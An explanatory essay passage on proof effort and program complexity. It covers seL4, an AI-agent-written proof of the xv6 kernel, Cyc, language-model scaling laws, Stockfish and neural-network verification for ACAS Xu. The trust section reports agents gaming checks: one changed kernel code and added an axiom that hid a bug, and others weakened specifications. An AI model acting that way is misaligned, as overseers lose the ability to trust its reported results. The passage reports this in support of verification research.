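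This relation holds across individual lemmas, so it does not by itself imply that doubling a program quadruples the length of its proof. Suppose a statement of size s needs about cs² lines of proof, for some constant c. Two separate statements of size s then need about 2cs² lines, while a single statement of size 2s needs about 4cs². Doubling a program therefore roughly doubles the proof if the added part needs only its own separate theorems, but may quadruple it if the new part interacts with everything else, because the statements get longer.

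Heiser applies the square rule to whole systems, assuming that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, S. Dividing a system into k equal modules would then reduce the effort to 1/k of the original, because k modules with specifications of size S/k need k × c(S/k)² = cS²/k lines of proof, where c is a constant. He calls this estimate highly optimistic, because the modules' specifications would be longer in total than the original. seL4 could not gain much from such a division, because its functions depend heavily on one another.

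There is little evidence on whole systems. According to figures in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*, seL4's specification is about 2.9 times as long as that of SeKVM, another verified system, and its proof is about 6.9 times as long. Under the square rule, the proof would be about 8.3 times as long. But the CertiKOS kernel has a shorter specification than SeKVM and a proof about four times as long. The systems also differ in design and tools, so these few comparisons can't establish a law.

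Changes to seL4 show more directly how much interaction between parts affects proof effort. One new feature, which combined a short sequence of existing operations, took a day to design and write and less than a week to prove. Another, a faster way for programs to reply to messages, changed less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to prove, or 17% of the original effort, because it broke invariants that the rest of the kernel relied on. In an earlier expansion, the team added 37% more code to the prototype and changed 12% of the existing code. Proving the new version added about 32% to the time already spent on proof. If proof effort grew with the square of code size, it would have added 88%.

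The team has kept updating the proof. *Comprehensive formal verification of an OS microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) called it the only proof of its size that people had kept current as the software changed. According to Heiser, it had grown to well over a million lines by 2026.

### AI provers and the seL4 theorems

Language models have made writing proofs much less work. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses small models trained on steps from existing seL4 proofs. At each point in a new proof, the model generates 128 possible next steps. Isabelle tries them, and other tools discard any that lead to a false statement or a duplicate. The search then continues from the most promising results. If it gets stuck, the system calls Sledgehammer, a conventional automatic prover.

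The best version proved 77.6% of the seL4 theorems kept out of its training, compared with 40.3% for Sledgehammer alone. The theorems it proved were mostly those with shorter human proofs. They accounted for only 36.2% of the lines in the human proofs, and the system proved only about 20% of theorems whose human proofs were longer than ten lines. People had already written each theorem and the lemmas its proof could use, so the system never had to come up with an invariant.

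In another experiment, He and colleagues gave the system the opening lines of each human proof and let it finish the proof. They estimate that this would save experts 71.1% of their proof-writing effort. They assume that every line is equally hard to write, but the opening lines may contain the main idea.

### The xv6 proof

The MIT project gave AI agents far more of the work. The project worked on xv6, a small operating system that MIT uses for teaching, whose kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly. Its developers did not design it to be proved correct. Unlike seL4, the xv6 kernel includes a file system and device drivers, runs on several cores, and can be interrupted while running its own code.

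*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) proves theorems about the 8,725 machine instructions that the compiler produces from this code, so the proof does not depend on the compiler being correct. It uses *concurrent separation logic*, which keeps track of which part of the system owns each piece of data. For example, a core must acquire the lock that guards a shared list before changing the list. The proof of the code that makes the change can then assume that no other core is changing the list. The proof can therefore deal with one function at a time, even though several cores run at once.

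One of the resulting theorems describes what a user can see. If the user types "echo hello world", the only outputs allowed are "hello world" and certain error messages. This requires the kernel to start up correctly, load the right program from the disk, share memory safely and recover from power cuts. The theorem also covers the command shell and several small programs.

The proof is about 1.6 million lines long, or about 240 for each line of the kernel. The agents wrote 1.27 million of them, and other tools generated the rest. The proof is this long partly because it covers the processor's behaviour in detail and the user programs. The agents also spelled out many steps that human authors would have left to automation, because this made the proof faster to check. An agent later translated the whole proof from the Rocq proof assistant to another, Lean, and the new version was about half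 as long.

Work on the proof uncovered 10 bugs in the kernel and one in a search program, which silently stopped reading when it reached a line of 1,023 or more characters. Another bug had survived because people had tested xv6 only on a simulator that started in a different mode from the one in the processor's specification. The kernel would have failed on hardware that followed the specification.

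The 102 days included building the proof method. If Kaashoek and Zeldovich had both worked full-time, their effort would come to less than 0.6 person-years, compared with 20 person-years for seL4's proof and tools. They spent less than $3,000 on Claude subscriptions, not counting rented computers and their own time. The seL4 team had to develop much of its technology, while Kaashoek and Zeldovich could start from an existing logic and an official model of the processor.

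The theorems also differ. The xv6 proof covers several cores, start-up and the disk, which the seL4 proof leaves out. But the seL4 team proved that every request to the kernel finishes, and later that the kernel can keep data confidential, neither of which the xv6 theorems establish. A system that never printed anything would satisfy the "hello world" theorem, so the researchers ran xv6 to confirm that it responds.

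*Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* had predicted in April 2025 that nobody would soon verify anything really like seL4 for much less. The prediction may still be right in a narrow sense, because xv6 is a teaching system and does not have to match seL4's speed. But xv6 has some features that the seL4 team avoided to keep its proof manageable, and verifying it still took a small fraction of the time.

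### What the people did

Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 instructions to the agents. Half were 13 words or shorter, often just a request to finish a particular proof. In the longer ones, the researchers chose the concepts that a proof would use, a task the agents did badly. When agents worked on the file system, for example, they described every operation in terms of the raw contents of the disk. Their specifications became so long and fragile that the agents could not finish the proofs. They succeeded after the researchers made them describe the system in terms of files and directories.

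Agents also struggled to work out which part of the system should own which shared data. Several times they added lemmas for days without getting closer to a result. The researchers then stopped them, discarded the work and started again with a more precise goal. Three of the hardest parts took three attempts each. So people still had to understand how the parts of the kernel fit together, but they no longer had to work through the details of every function.

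Maintenance took much less human effort. Any change to xv6 can move instructions to new addresses and break proofs throughout the system. The researchers updated the proof for a new version of the code 26 times. A typical update took an agent 35 minutes and required two instructions from a person. The slowest took 12.2 hours, after a change that also altered what the code was supposed to do. Most of the updates were mechanical, so they are weak evidence of how much work a major new feature would take.

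### Trusting a proof that nobody has read

Kaashoek and Zeldovich relied on Rocq to check the agents' proofs and did not inspect them themselves. Rocq accepts a proof, whoever wrote it, only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, so it rejects a proof in which a language model invents a lemma or misapplies a rule. A trained model that nobody fully understands can therefore produce reliable evidence about a program, if the checker is sound. A checker is easier to examine than a model. Isabelle, for example, can export its proofs to a separate checker that is small and simple.

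The checker does not protect against false assumptions, though. Proof assistants let authors add *axioms*, statements that the checker accepts without proof. One agent that could not complete a proof changed the kernel's code and added an axiom, which hid a bug that the agent had not noticed. To catch added axioms, the researchers have Rocq list every axiom the final theorem depends on.

An agent can also prove the wrong theorem. Early in the project, agents sometimes weakened a specification to make its proof easier. Most such changes do little harm, because the final theorem depends on the specifications of individual functions fitting together, and Rocq rejects it if they do not. But Rocq has no similar check for whether the final theorem itself is too weak. Late in the project, the researchers asked an agent whether all the work was complete, and it replied that the crash-recovery proof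 was not. The theorem assumed that the system started with a fresh copy of the original disk after every crash, so it did not cover recovering a user's files. An agent had recorded the problem in a long document that the researchers had not read in full.

Someone therefore has to check that the final theorem means what it should. For the "hello world" theorem, that means checking 4,627 lines of definitions, plus about 21,000 lines for the official processor model. That is far less than 1.6 million lines, but these definitions can also be wrong. The researchers found a bug in the processor model when they could not complete a proof that relied on it. They also ran 77 small test programs on a simulator, a real circuit board and a simulated chip design, and found 35 differences from their model of the computer. For example, their original model assumed that a disk handles requests in order,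 but the simulator's disk sometimes did not.

AI agents have greatly reduced the work of proving a program correct when people can define exactly what it should do. People lack such a definition for many of the tasks where training has the greatest advantage over hand-written code.

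## Cyc and language models as two ways to give a machine general knowledge

The proofs about seL4 and xv6 depended on exact definitions of what a kernel should do. Nobody has an exact definition of common sense, but people have tried to give computers common sense in two different ways. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge by hand, one fact or rule at a time. The makers of language models instead train a network to predict text, and the network acquires knowledge as it learns to do this.

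### Writing down common sense

Lenat wanted Cyc to have the knowledge that writers leave out because every reader already has it. One example in Lenat (1995) is "You have to be awake to eat". Another is that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. By 1995, Cyc had about a million of these statements, or *assertions*.

Cyc's staff read ordinary text and looked for places where the writer relied on the reader's knowledge. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give the example "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet." Readers know that the head is the horse's, and that if the word were "roof", it would be the barn's. A staff member would note that horses have heads and that barns have roofs but no heads. The staff then made each statement as general as possible ("animals have heads")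 and added related ones, for instance that two horses do not share a head.

Cyc must be able to infer that a moose is not a mouse, and 10,000 common kinds of living thing make about 50 million such pairs. Instead of entering each pair, the staff gave Cyc the biologists' classification of species and a single general rule that two groups have no members in common unless one group is part of the other.

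Rules that seem harmless individually can also produce errors when combined. Cyc once inferred that a bronze statue would still be a statue after someone melted it, because it had a rule that bronze stays bronze and no rule that a statue needs a shape. To limit such errors, the staff put each assertion in a *context*, such as a period of history or a religion, and Cyc applies it only there. This is a form of modularity, but it adds work. By 2010 Cyc had more than 20,000 contexts, and a trained person could need several minutes to choose the right one for a new assertion.

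### One inference in Cyc

Lenat and Marcus work through a small example. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? Cyc needs six rules:

1. People love their children.
2. Learning that someone you love has achieved something important makes you happy.
3. When something makes you happy, you smile.
4. Taking a first step is an important achievement.
5. If you see an event, you know who did what.
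6. A daughter is one of her parents' children.

Cyc stores these in formal logic. The first one becomes

∀x ∀y (person(x) ∧ parent(x, y) → loves(x, y))

or "for any x and y, if x is a person and a parent of y, then x loves y".

To prove that the person is smiling, Cyc first assumes that they are not. Rules 6 and 1 imply that people love their daughters, so this person loves this daughter. Rule 5 implies that the person knows she has taken her first step, and rule 4 implies that this step is an important achievement. Rule 2 then implies that the person is happy, and rule 3 implies that they are smiling. This contradicts the assumption, so Cyc rejects it and answers yes. If the user asks why, Cyc can print the whole chain, along with the origin of every rule.

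The logic is sound, but the rules are only usually true. If each of the six rules held 95% of the time, to use an invented number, and exceptions occurred independently, all six would hold about 74% of the time. Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps, and even at 99% per step, all hundred steps would hold only 37% of the time. A complete explanation therefore doesn't prove that the answer is right, though it has the real advantage of letting a reader see which step to doubt.

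Speed was a bigger problem. Lenat's team first hoped that one general method of reasoning would work for everything. It was so slow that more than a million queries in a row timed out when they reached it, and the team switched it off around 2013. Cyc relies instead on specialised programs. One of them stores every chain of locations in advance, so it can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way in one step. Cyc had 20 of these programs in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023.

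### What Cyc cost and achieved

According to Liu's *Cyc*, the project took about $200 million and 2,000 person-years to produce about 30 million assertions. Lenat and Marcus give the same figure for labour. They also report that when Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, tried larger teams, total output usually fell because the work became less coherent and the chains of command grew longer. This is an example of Brooks's law, although most of the work on Cyc was not programming.

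However, Liu's figures suggest that the cost of each new assertion fell about sevenfold between 1990–2010 and the years after 2015. Later assertions may have been easier to add, since many came from customers' existing business rules. Either way, Cyc is poor evidence that hand-written knowledge gets more expensive with every addition. Its problem was that tens of millions of assertions were not enough to give it general knowledge.

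Lenat expected Cyc to contain enough knowledge by the mid-1990s to learn the rest by reading. It never reached that stage, and Liu found no evidence of general intelligence after 40 years. Cyc did have some commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes one in finance, where Cyc flagged a possible case of insider dealing. It used an organisational chart showing that two people had once sat next to each other, and a rule that people who sit together know each other.

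Outside researchers could rarely test such results. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) calls Cyc's reception outside the company lukewarm and suggests that its secrecy may be one reason. Cyc also never competed on public benchmarks, so the number of assertions it contained is much better documented than what it could do with them.

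### How a language model gets its knowledge

A language model starts with no facts. Its makers split a huge collection of text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and train the network to give a probability for each possible next token. As with the spam filter, the loss is −ln p, here averaged over the text, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next.

If the text about the wet horse continues "so the groom dried its mane", a network that gives "mane" a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6 on that word, and one that gives it 5% has a loss of 3.0. A network can reach the lower loss by using the fact that horses have manes and barns do not, so gradient descent favours weights that have the same effect as knowing that fact. Nobody enters the fact or decides where in the network it should go.

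The program that trains a language model can be very short. Karpathy's nanoGPT, a deliberately simple example, has two main files of about 300 lines each. On eight graphics chips, it can reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, in about four days. It relies on PyTorch, a large hand-written library, but PyTorch contains no general knowledge about the world.

Larger language models need more data and computation, but not more hand-written code about the world. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need roughly 90,000 years to get through that much English. The model has 405 billion weights, and its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

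People wrote down the knowledge in a language model, mostly for other people and without knowing that anyone would train a model on it. Cyc's staff had to supply what those writers left unstated. A network can learn some of this unstated knowledge too, because it affects which words come next in a text.

Lenat and Marcus objected that language models were unreliable. In 2023 ChatGPT told them that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then said there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. Later models rarely make such crude mistakes. But when a language model gives a wrong answer, there is still no list of rules to inspect, as there is in Cyc.

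### What ten times the computing power buys

Researchers noticed around 2020 that a language model's loss falls quite smoothly as its makers add weights, text and computing power. Formulas for this relationship are known as *scaling laws*. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published one of the most influential, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models and fitted

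L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is an estimate of the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, since nobody can predict every word that a person will write next. The other two terms are the extra loss from having too small a network and too little text.

DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion weights and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of

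1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

Training takes about 6ND operations. For each token, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition to make the prediction, and in about four more operations to work out the adjustment. Ten times the computing power therefore pays for about 3.16 times as many weights and 3.16 times as much text. The loss becomes

1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118 = 1.86

The typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token (a geometric average) rises only from about 14.4% to 15.5%, because most of the original loss was unavoidable. The avoidable part has fallen by 29%. Another tenfold increase in computing power would lower the loss by only about 0.05. Halving the avoidable part takes about 100 times as much computing power.

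Training thus also has a steep diseconomy of scale. Unlike with large hand-written systems, a company can handle it largely by buying machines and electricity. The formula includes no work to explain the existing weights to new colleagues.

The exact numbers are uncertain. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI refitted part of Hoffmann's data and got different constants. Under their constants, the same tenfold increase lowers the loss from 1.97 to 1.92. Loss is also only a rough guide to what a model can do, since nobody can use the formula to predict whether a model with a loss of 1.86 can write a legal contract.

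A scaling law also describes one way of training, and people keep finding better ones. Chinchilla, for example, used about as much computing power as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with four times as many weights, but did better because Hoffmann's team trained it on more text. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that such improvements make training about six times more efficient every year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3 × 10²⁴ in two years.

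Jared Kaplan, who led some of the first work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a similar account in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, at most 2.6 times as many as Llama 3.1 took two years earlier. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas.

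### The work that training leaves to people

People can train a language model without understanding the finished program, but they do need to understand the training process. Much of the work is choosing and cleaning data. For Llama 3, Meta's engineers removed duplicates and poor-quality pages, and ran small trial models to decide how much of each kind of text to include. About half of the final mixture was general knowledge, a quarter was mathematics and reasoning, and most of the rest was code.

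A network that predicts text well may still be a poor assistant, because it may continue a question with more questions. To correct this, people write sample answers and rank the network's own answers. Developers use the rankings to train a second network to score answers, then train the first to produce answers that score highly. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers. Evaluators preferred a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, more than 100 times as many, but no such training.

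Keeping the machines running is another large job. Meta trained the biggest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 chips and counted 419 unexpected interruptions over one 54-day period, or about one every three hours. Most came from faulty hardware. When Meta trained an earlier model, OPT-175B, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts in two months. The training itself also went wrong at times, when the loss shot up and engineers had to go back to a saved copy and continue with smaller adjustments to the model.

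Published costs often leave most of this out. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 cost about $5.6 million, but said this excluded earlier research and experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, and that less than half of it went to final training runs for released models.

Cyc's $200 million over 40 years is small by comparison, but the difference in spending doesn't fully explain the result. One common estimate puts the computing for GPT-3's final training run at under $5 million, and GPT-3 could already write and answer questions on a far wider range of subjects than anyone had demonstrated with Cyc. Cyc's staff also had to do more work for each new area of knowledge, whereas a team that has built a good training process can add a million pages about botany without hiring a botanist,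 though it may need one to check the model's answers.

### The bitter lesson and a test in chess

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), thinks this pattern runs throughout the history of AI. *The Bitter Lesson*, his 2019 essay, argues that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into their programs, which helps at first but later limits progress, and that general methods that can use more computing power eventually do better. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because researchers find the losing approach more satisfying. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

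The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton the same year, arguing that people still supply a lot of the intelligence. For example, they designed image networks so that a pattern learned in one corner of a picture also works in the others. Kaplan's 2026 account supports part of this reply, since better algorithms also come from research. But Sutton objected to building in knowledge about the world, and these are ideas about how to learn.

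Cyc and language models differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to settle whether learned systems escape the complexity limits of hand-written software. The chess program Stockfish allows a cleaner comparison because its developers replaced one hand-written part with a neural network and left the rest unchanged.

Stockfish chooses a move by searching through possible continuations and scoring each resulting position. Until 2020, a hand-written function calculated the score from chess concepts such as king safety and pawn structure. Programmers had refined it for years. They tested each change by having volunteers' computers play thousands of games between the old and new versions, and kept it if the new version did better.

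In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small network that could do the same job. Its inputs record where each piece stands relative to a king. Each of the king's 64 possible squares has 641 inputs (ten kinds of other piece on 64 squares, plus one spare), for a total of 41,024. The first layer turns these into 256 numbers, so it has about 10.5 million weights. Only a few inputs change when a piece moves, so Stockfish can usually update the 256 numbers with a few additions and subtractions instead of recalculating them in full.

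The network was still slower than the hand-written function, so Stockfish could examine fewer positions in the same time, but it played much better. In a test of 60,000 games against the old version, the new one won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. That is a score of 63%, or a gain of about 93 points on the Elo chess rating scale.

The developers kept the old function for almost three more years, mainly for positions where one side was so far ahead that a quick, rough score was enough. They deleted it in July 2023, which removed about a quarter of Stockfish's code and lowered the engine's rating by about 2 Elo points.

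The developers considered the old function probably the best of its kind, so bad programming does not explain why the network beat it. The new program still relied on human knowledge. It kept the search that people had written, and its first network learned from millions of scores that the older Stockfish had calculated by searching ahead. The program became smaller only in lines of code, since some 10 million numbers that nobody reads replaced the old function's readable rules.

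The developers could accept this because chess has an excellent *test oracle*, a way to decide whether an output is right. The rules determine who won, and volunteers' computers can easily play more games, so people can tell that a network plays better without understanding how it works. Statements about history or medicine can't be checked as easily or with as much certainty.

### Could a readable program do the same job?

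The hand-written function in Stockfish lost to a network, but a better readable function might exist. There might also be a readable alternative to language models. Some writers on AI risk, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, have complained that modern AI consists of "giant inscrutable matrices" (tables of numbers, here the model's weights) and have wished for AI that people could read.

In the 2023 essay *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, the blogger 1a3orn argues that no such alternative is likely to exist. Part of the evidence is that animals became intelligent by growing large numbers of simple connected cells, and that engineers spent many years on other kinds of program before networks overtook them. 1a3orn also thinks matrices are about the easiest network-like systems to study, because anyone can copy them and read every number, which isn't possible with living brain cells.

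1a3orn argues that a network's complexity comes from its subject matter. Image networks develop detectors for lines, then curves, eyes and faces, because pictures contain those things. People can write about anything that exists, could exist or could not exist, so a system that predicts their writing has to represent all of it. 1a3orn therefore expects any program that predicts text as well as GPT-4 to be very hard to understand at first, whatever its design. Sutton made a similar point in 2019, calling the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex". 1a3orn is still hopeful, and compares today's networks to Tycho Brahe's tables of planetary positions, which looked hopeless until Kepler found the laws behind them.

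Neel Nanda, who studies the insides of neural networks, agreed in the comments that models designed to be readable seem doomed, but he did not accept that the subject matter causes all the difficulty. Some of it comes from the networks themselves. In *superposition*, for example, a network uses the same group of numbers for many unrelated things, and a reader has to untangle them before finding what the network represents about the world.

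Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, questioned the evidence from nature because evolution never selected brains for being easy to read. The absence of a readable brain is therefore weak evidence about whether one is possible. Byrnes also pointed out that readability is a matter of degree. A system with one part that predicts what will happen and another that evaluates whether it would be good is easier to study than a system that mixes the two, even if nobody can read either part completely.

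Another commenter imagined a version of ChatGPT that skilled programmers had written in clean Python. It would have a chess engine, an algebra package and a rhyme checker for poetry, along with a list of facts that includes "Penguins live in Antarctica". If someone changed "Antarctica" to "Canada", penguins would appear in its poems about Canada instead of those about Antarctica. The commenter accepted that writing this program by hand would be slow, but asked whether an algorithm could generate it.

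Cyc is the closest anyone has come to a readable program with general knowledge, and its staff could edit a fact and see the effects. It also suggests how long the list of facts would have to be. Even a program made of readable parts may be too large for anyone to understand as a whole. If a Python version of the largest Llama 3.1 model needed only one line for every thousand weights, a ratio invented for illustration, it would have 405 million lines, more than nine times as many as Linux. People could still gain a lot from such a program, because someone checking its medical advice could probably ignore its code for playing chess.

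Commenters on *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* also debated whether successful research on networks would prove 1a3orn wrong. One argued that explaining a network means translating it into a readable program, so if the research can succeed, such a program must exist and people could, in principle, have written it directly. The reply was that a program can exist even if people can't find it. Many networks have an exact equivalent in the form of a *decision tree*, a long series of yes-or-no questions, but the tree may be astronomically large, and methods that build trees directly might never find it. Another commenter answered that people are better at finding such programs than tree-building algorithms are, and said that hand-written chess evaluation had been improving steadily until networks cut that progress short.

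Stockfish provides some evidence for each side. People wrote a strong, readable evaluation for it, but a network trained partly on that evaluation's output then beat it easily. Nobody has come close to writing a readable program equal to a modern language model, though it hasn't been shown to be impossible. The most practical route to such a program may be to train a network first and explain it afterwards.

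### Legg's theorem

Cole Wyeth, a researcher writing in May 2025, expects that even a short, elegant algorithm for intelligence would become complicated as it learned, much as a few hundred lines of training code produce billions of weights. The reasoning is based partly on data compression. The description "01 repeated 500 times" is shorter than the 1,000 digits it stands for because it uses their pattern, and a perfectly compressed description has no pattern left to use. If learning is a kind of compression, knowledge in its most compact form should look like random noise to an outsider.

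Wyeth calls this intuitive speculation. Real networks are also far from perfectly compressed, since engineers can often remove many weights with little loss of accuracy. But even without perfect compression, someone may understand a simple learning algorithm and still know little about what it has learned.

Wyeth also cites a mathematical result about how simple a powerful predictor can be. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) calls a predictor universal if its predictions eventually become correct on every pattern a computer can produce. Ray Solomonoff devised an elegant universal predictor in the 1960s, but no computer can run it. Legg (2006) asked in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* whether a predictor that computers can run could be both simple and nearly as powerful.

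Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, considered endless sequences of 0s and 1s. The complexity K of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A predictor is a program that reads any finite beginning of a sequence and outputs a guess for the next bit. It *learns* a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes, so that from some point on every guess is right. The theorem states that if a predictor p can learn every sequence with complexity up to n, then

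K(p) > n − c

where K(p) is the length of the shortest program that computes the same guesses as p, and c is a constant that does not depend on n or p. Legg also showed that a predictor only slightly longer than n bits is enough. The simplest predictor that can learn everything up to a given complexity is therefore about that complex itself.

For any given predictor, the proof builds a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the predictor's guess. If the predictor guesses 0 first and then always repeats the last bit, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. A program for such a sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n cannot fail on one that simple, so the sequence it gets wrong must have a complexity above n. The predictor's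 own complexity must therefore be nearly n or more.

The theorem concerns predictors that can learn *every* sequence up to some complexity, so it does not imply that language models have to be complicated because the world is. A simple predictor can learn many sequences far more complex than itself. For example, one that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that starts with a billion random bits and continues with 0s forever.

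The sequences that do require a complex predictor are also practically impossible to compute. Legg proved that if a program can print a sequence in fewer than 2ⁿ steps to reach the nth bit, for all large n, then one small, fixed predictor can learn it. That predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and uses the first one that matches the sequence so far. Human writing is presumably not that hard to compute, so this predictor could learn it.

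This small predictor is far too slow to use. After just 100 bits, it would need about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps to make its next guess, while the whole training of Llama 3.1's largest model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Real models have to make good guesses quickly after limited training. That may well force them to be complex, but Legg's theorem doesn't prove it, because the theorem allows unlimited time and data. The extra complexity in the theorem is also information that a predictor could never learn from the sequence, whereas a language model gets most of its complexity from its training text. Finally, complexity here means program length, and a long program can still be readable.

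A second theorem in the paper limits what people can prove about predictors. Any consistent system of axioms that can express the question has a limit m. For any n above m, nobody can use those axioms to prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n. If such proofs existed for every n, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one for a given n, then print the predictor. That program would need only about log n bits plus a constant, so the predictor would be that simple too, which the first theorem rules out for large n. Legg thinks m is only about 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms and computer. The theorem does not rule out proofs of narrower properties, such as that a particular network never gives a particular wrong answer.

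## Proving properties of a small neural network for aircraft collision avoidance

Legg's theorems do not rule out proving narrow properties of a particular network. The first tools for such proofs could handle only very small networks. The best-known test case for later tools is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions.

The designers of ACAS Xu first calculated the best advice for a huge number of situations and stored it in a table. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which raised doubts about whether it would fit on certified aircraft computers. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied a prototype that replaces the table with 45 small neural networks, which together need less than 3 megabytes.

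Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" (no need to turn) and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. It chooses which network to use based on the previous advice, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose their safe vertical separation, for which the designers picked nine values. There are therefore 5 × 9 = 45 networks.

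Every network has 300 *ReLU* units in six layers. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero, as the spam-filter network did with its sums.

People can check a table entry by entry, but a network also gives advice for the infinitely many situations between the entries. Engineers had tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests cannot rule out bad advice in an encounter nobody simulated.

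### What the researchers tried to prove

Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties. One is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. The property is defined for an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead. The intruder is flying in almost exactly the opposite direction at 960 feet per second or more, and the aircraft is flying at 980 feet per second or more. The researchers proved this property for all 42 networks to which it applies.

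The proof covers every combination of numbers within those limits, but the limits are narrow. The aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they are less than a second apart. A network could have this property and still give terrible advice five seconds earlier.

Choosing the properties also took judgement. One property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. Of the 36 networks tested, 35 violated it, but the researchers later accepted the behaviour because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. Checking another property revealed a real fault, in which a network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already hinted at this fault, and the plan was to retrain the network.

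Even a network with all ten properties might not prevent collisions, because that also depends on how the aircraft move. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, show how to connect the two kinds of proof, using a simple model of a car on a straight road in a crosswind. They wanted to prove that the car never leaves the road, provided that the wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step and the position sensor is never off by more than 0.25. A conventional proof about the car's motion reduces this to a single condition on the network that steers it. Whenever the current sensor reading c and the previous reading p are both within 3.25 metres of the centre of the road, the network's output must satisfy

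−1.25 < output + 2c − p < 1.25

An automatic tool can then check the network on its own. The two proofs have to fit together exactly, which is easy to get wrong. For example, the car's network uses positions rescaled from a range of −4 to 4 metres to a range of 0 to 1, so the limit of 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625. Daggitt and colleagues wrote a program to automate such translations. Katz and colleagues left the equivalent step for ACAS Xu to future work.

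### A network with two units

A very small network shows why these proofs are difficult. Let x be any number from −1 to 1, and let

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The simplest way to find an upper limit on y is to consider each unit separately. ReLU(x) is at most 1 and so is ReLU(−x), so y is at most 2. This limit is correct but higher than necessary, because the two units can't both be 1 at the same time.

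Splitting the problem by the sign of x gives a better answer. If x is positive or zero, the second unit outputs 0 and y = x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first unit outputs 0 and y = −x, which is again at most 1. The true limit is therefore 1.

Once the sign of every unit's input is known, a ReLU network is a linear formula, and standard methods can quickly find its largest value. But 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ sign patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is far too many to try.

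### Reluplex

Katz and colleagues' method, Reluplex, delays splitting for as long as possible by temporarily allowing inconsistent values in the network, then correcting them one at a time.

Suppose the question is whether y can be 0.5 in the small network. Reluplex starts with every number at 0 and sets y to 0.5. The outputs of the two units must now add up to 0.5, so it raises the first unit's output to 0.5. That unit's input is still 0, which breaks the ReLU rule, so Reluplex raises the input to 0.5 as well. This makes x equal to 0.5. The second unit then has an input of −0.5 and an output of 0, which satisfies the ReLU rule. All the constraints now hold, so Reluplex has found an answer without splitting.

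To prove a property, Reluplex searches in the same way for an input that violates it. If it has to repair the same unit five times, it splits on the unit's sign and explores both cases. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the signs of all the rest.

Some of the results Katz and colleagues reported were:

| Property | Result | Computing time |
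|---|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 if the intruder is distant and much slower | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 4.6 days |
| No "clear of conflict" if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching | Proved for 42 networks | 7.8 hours |
| "Strong right" if the intruder is near and approaching from the left | Proved for 1 network | 5.4 hours |
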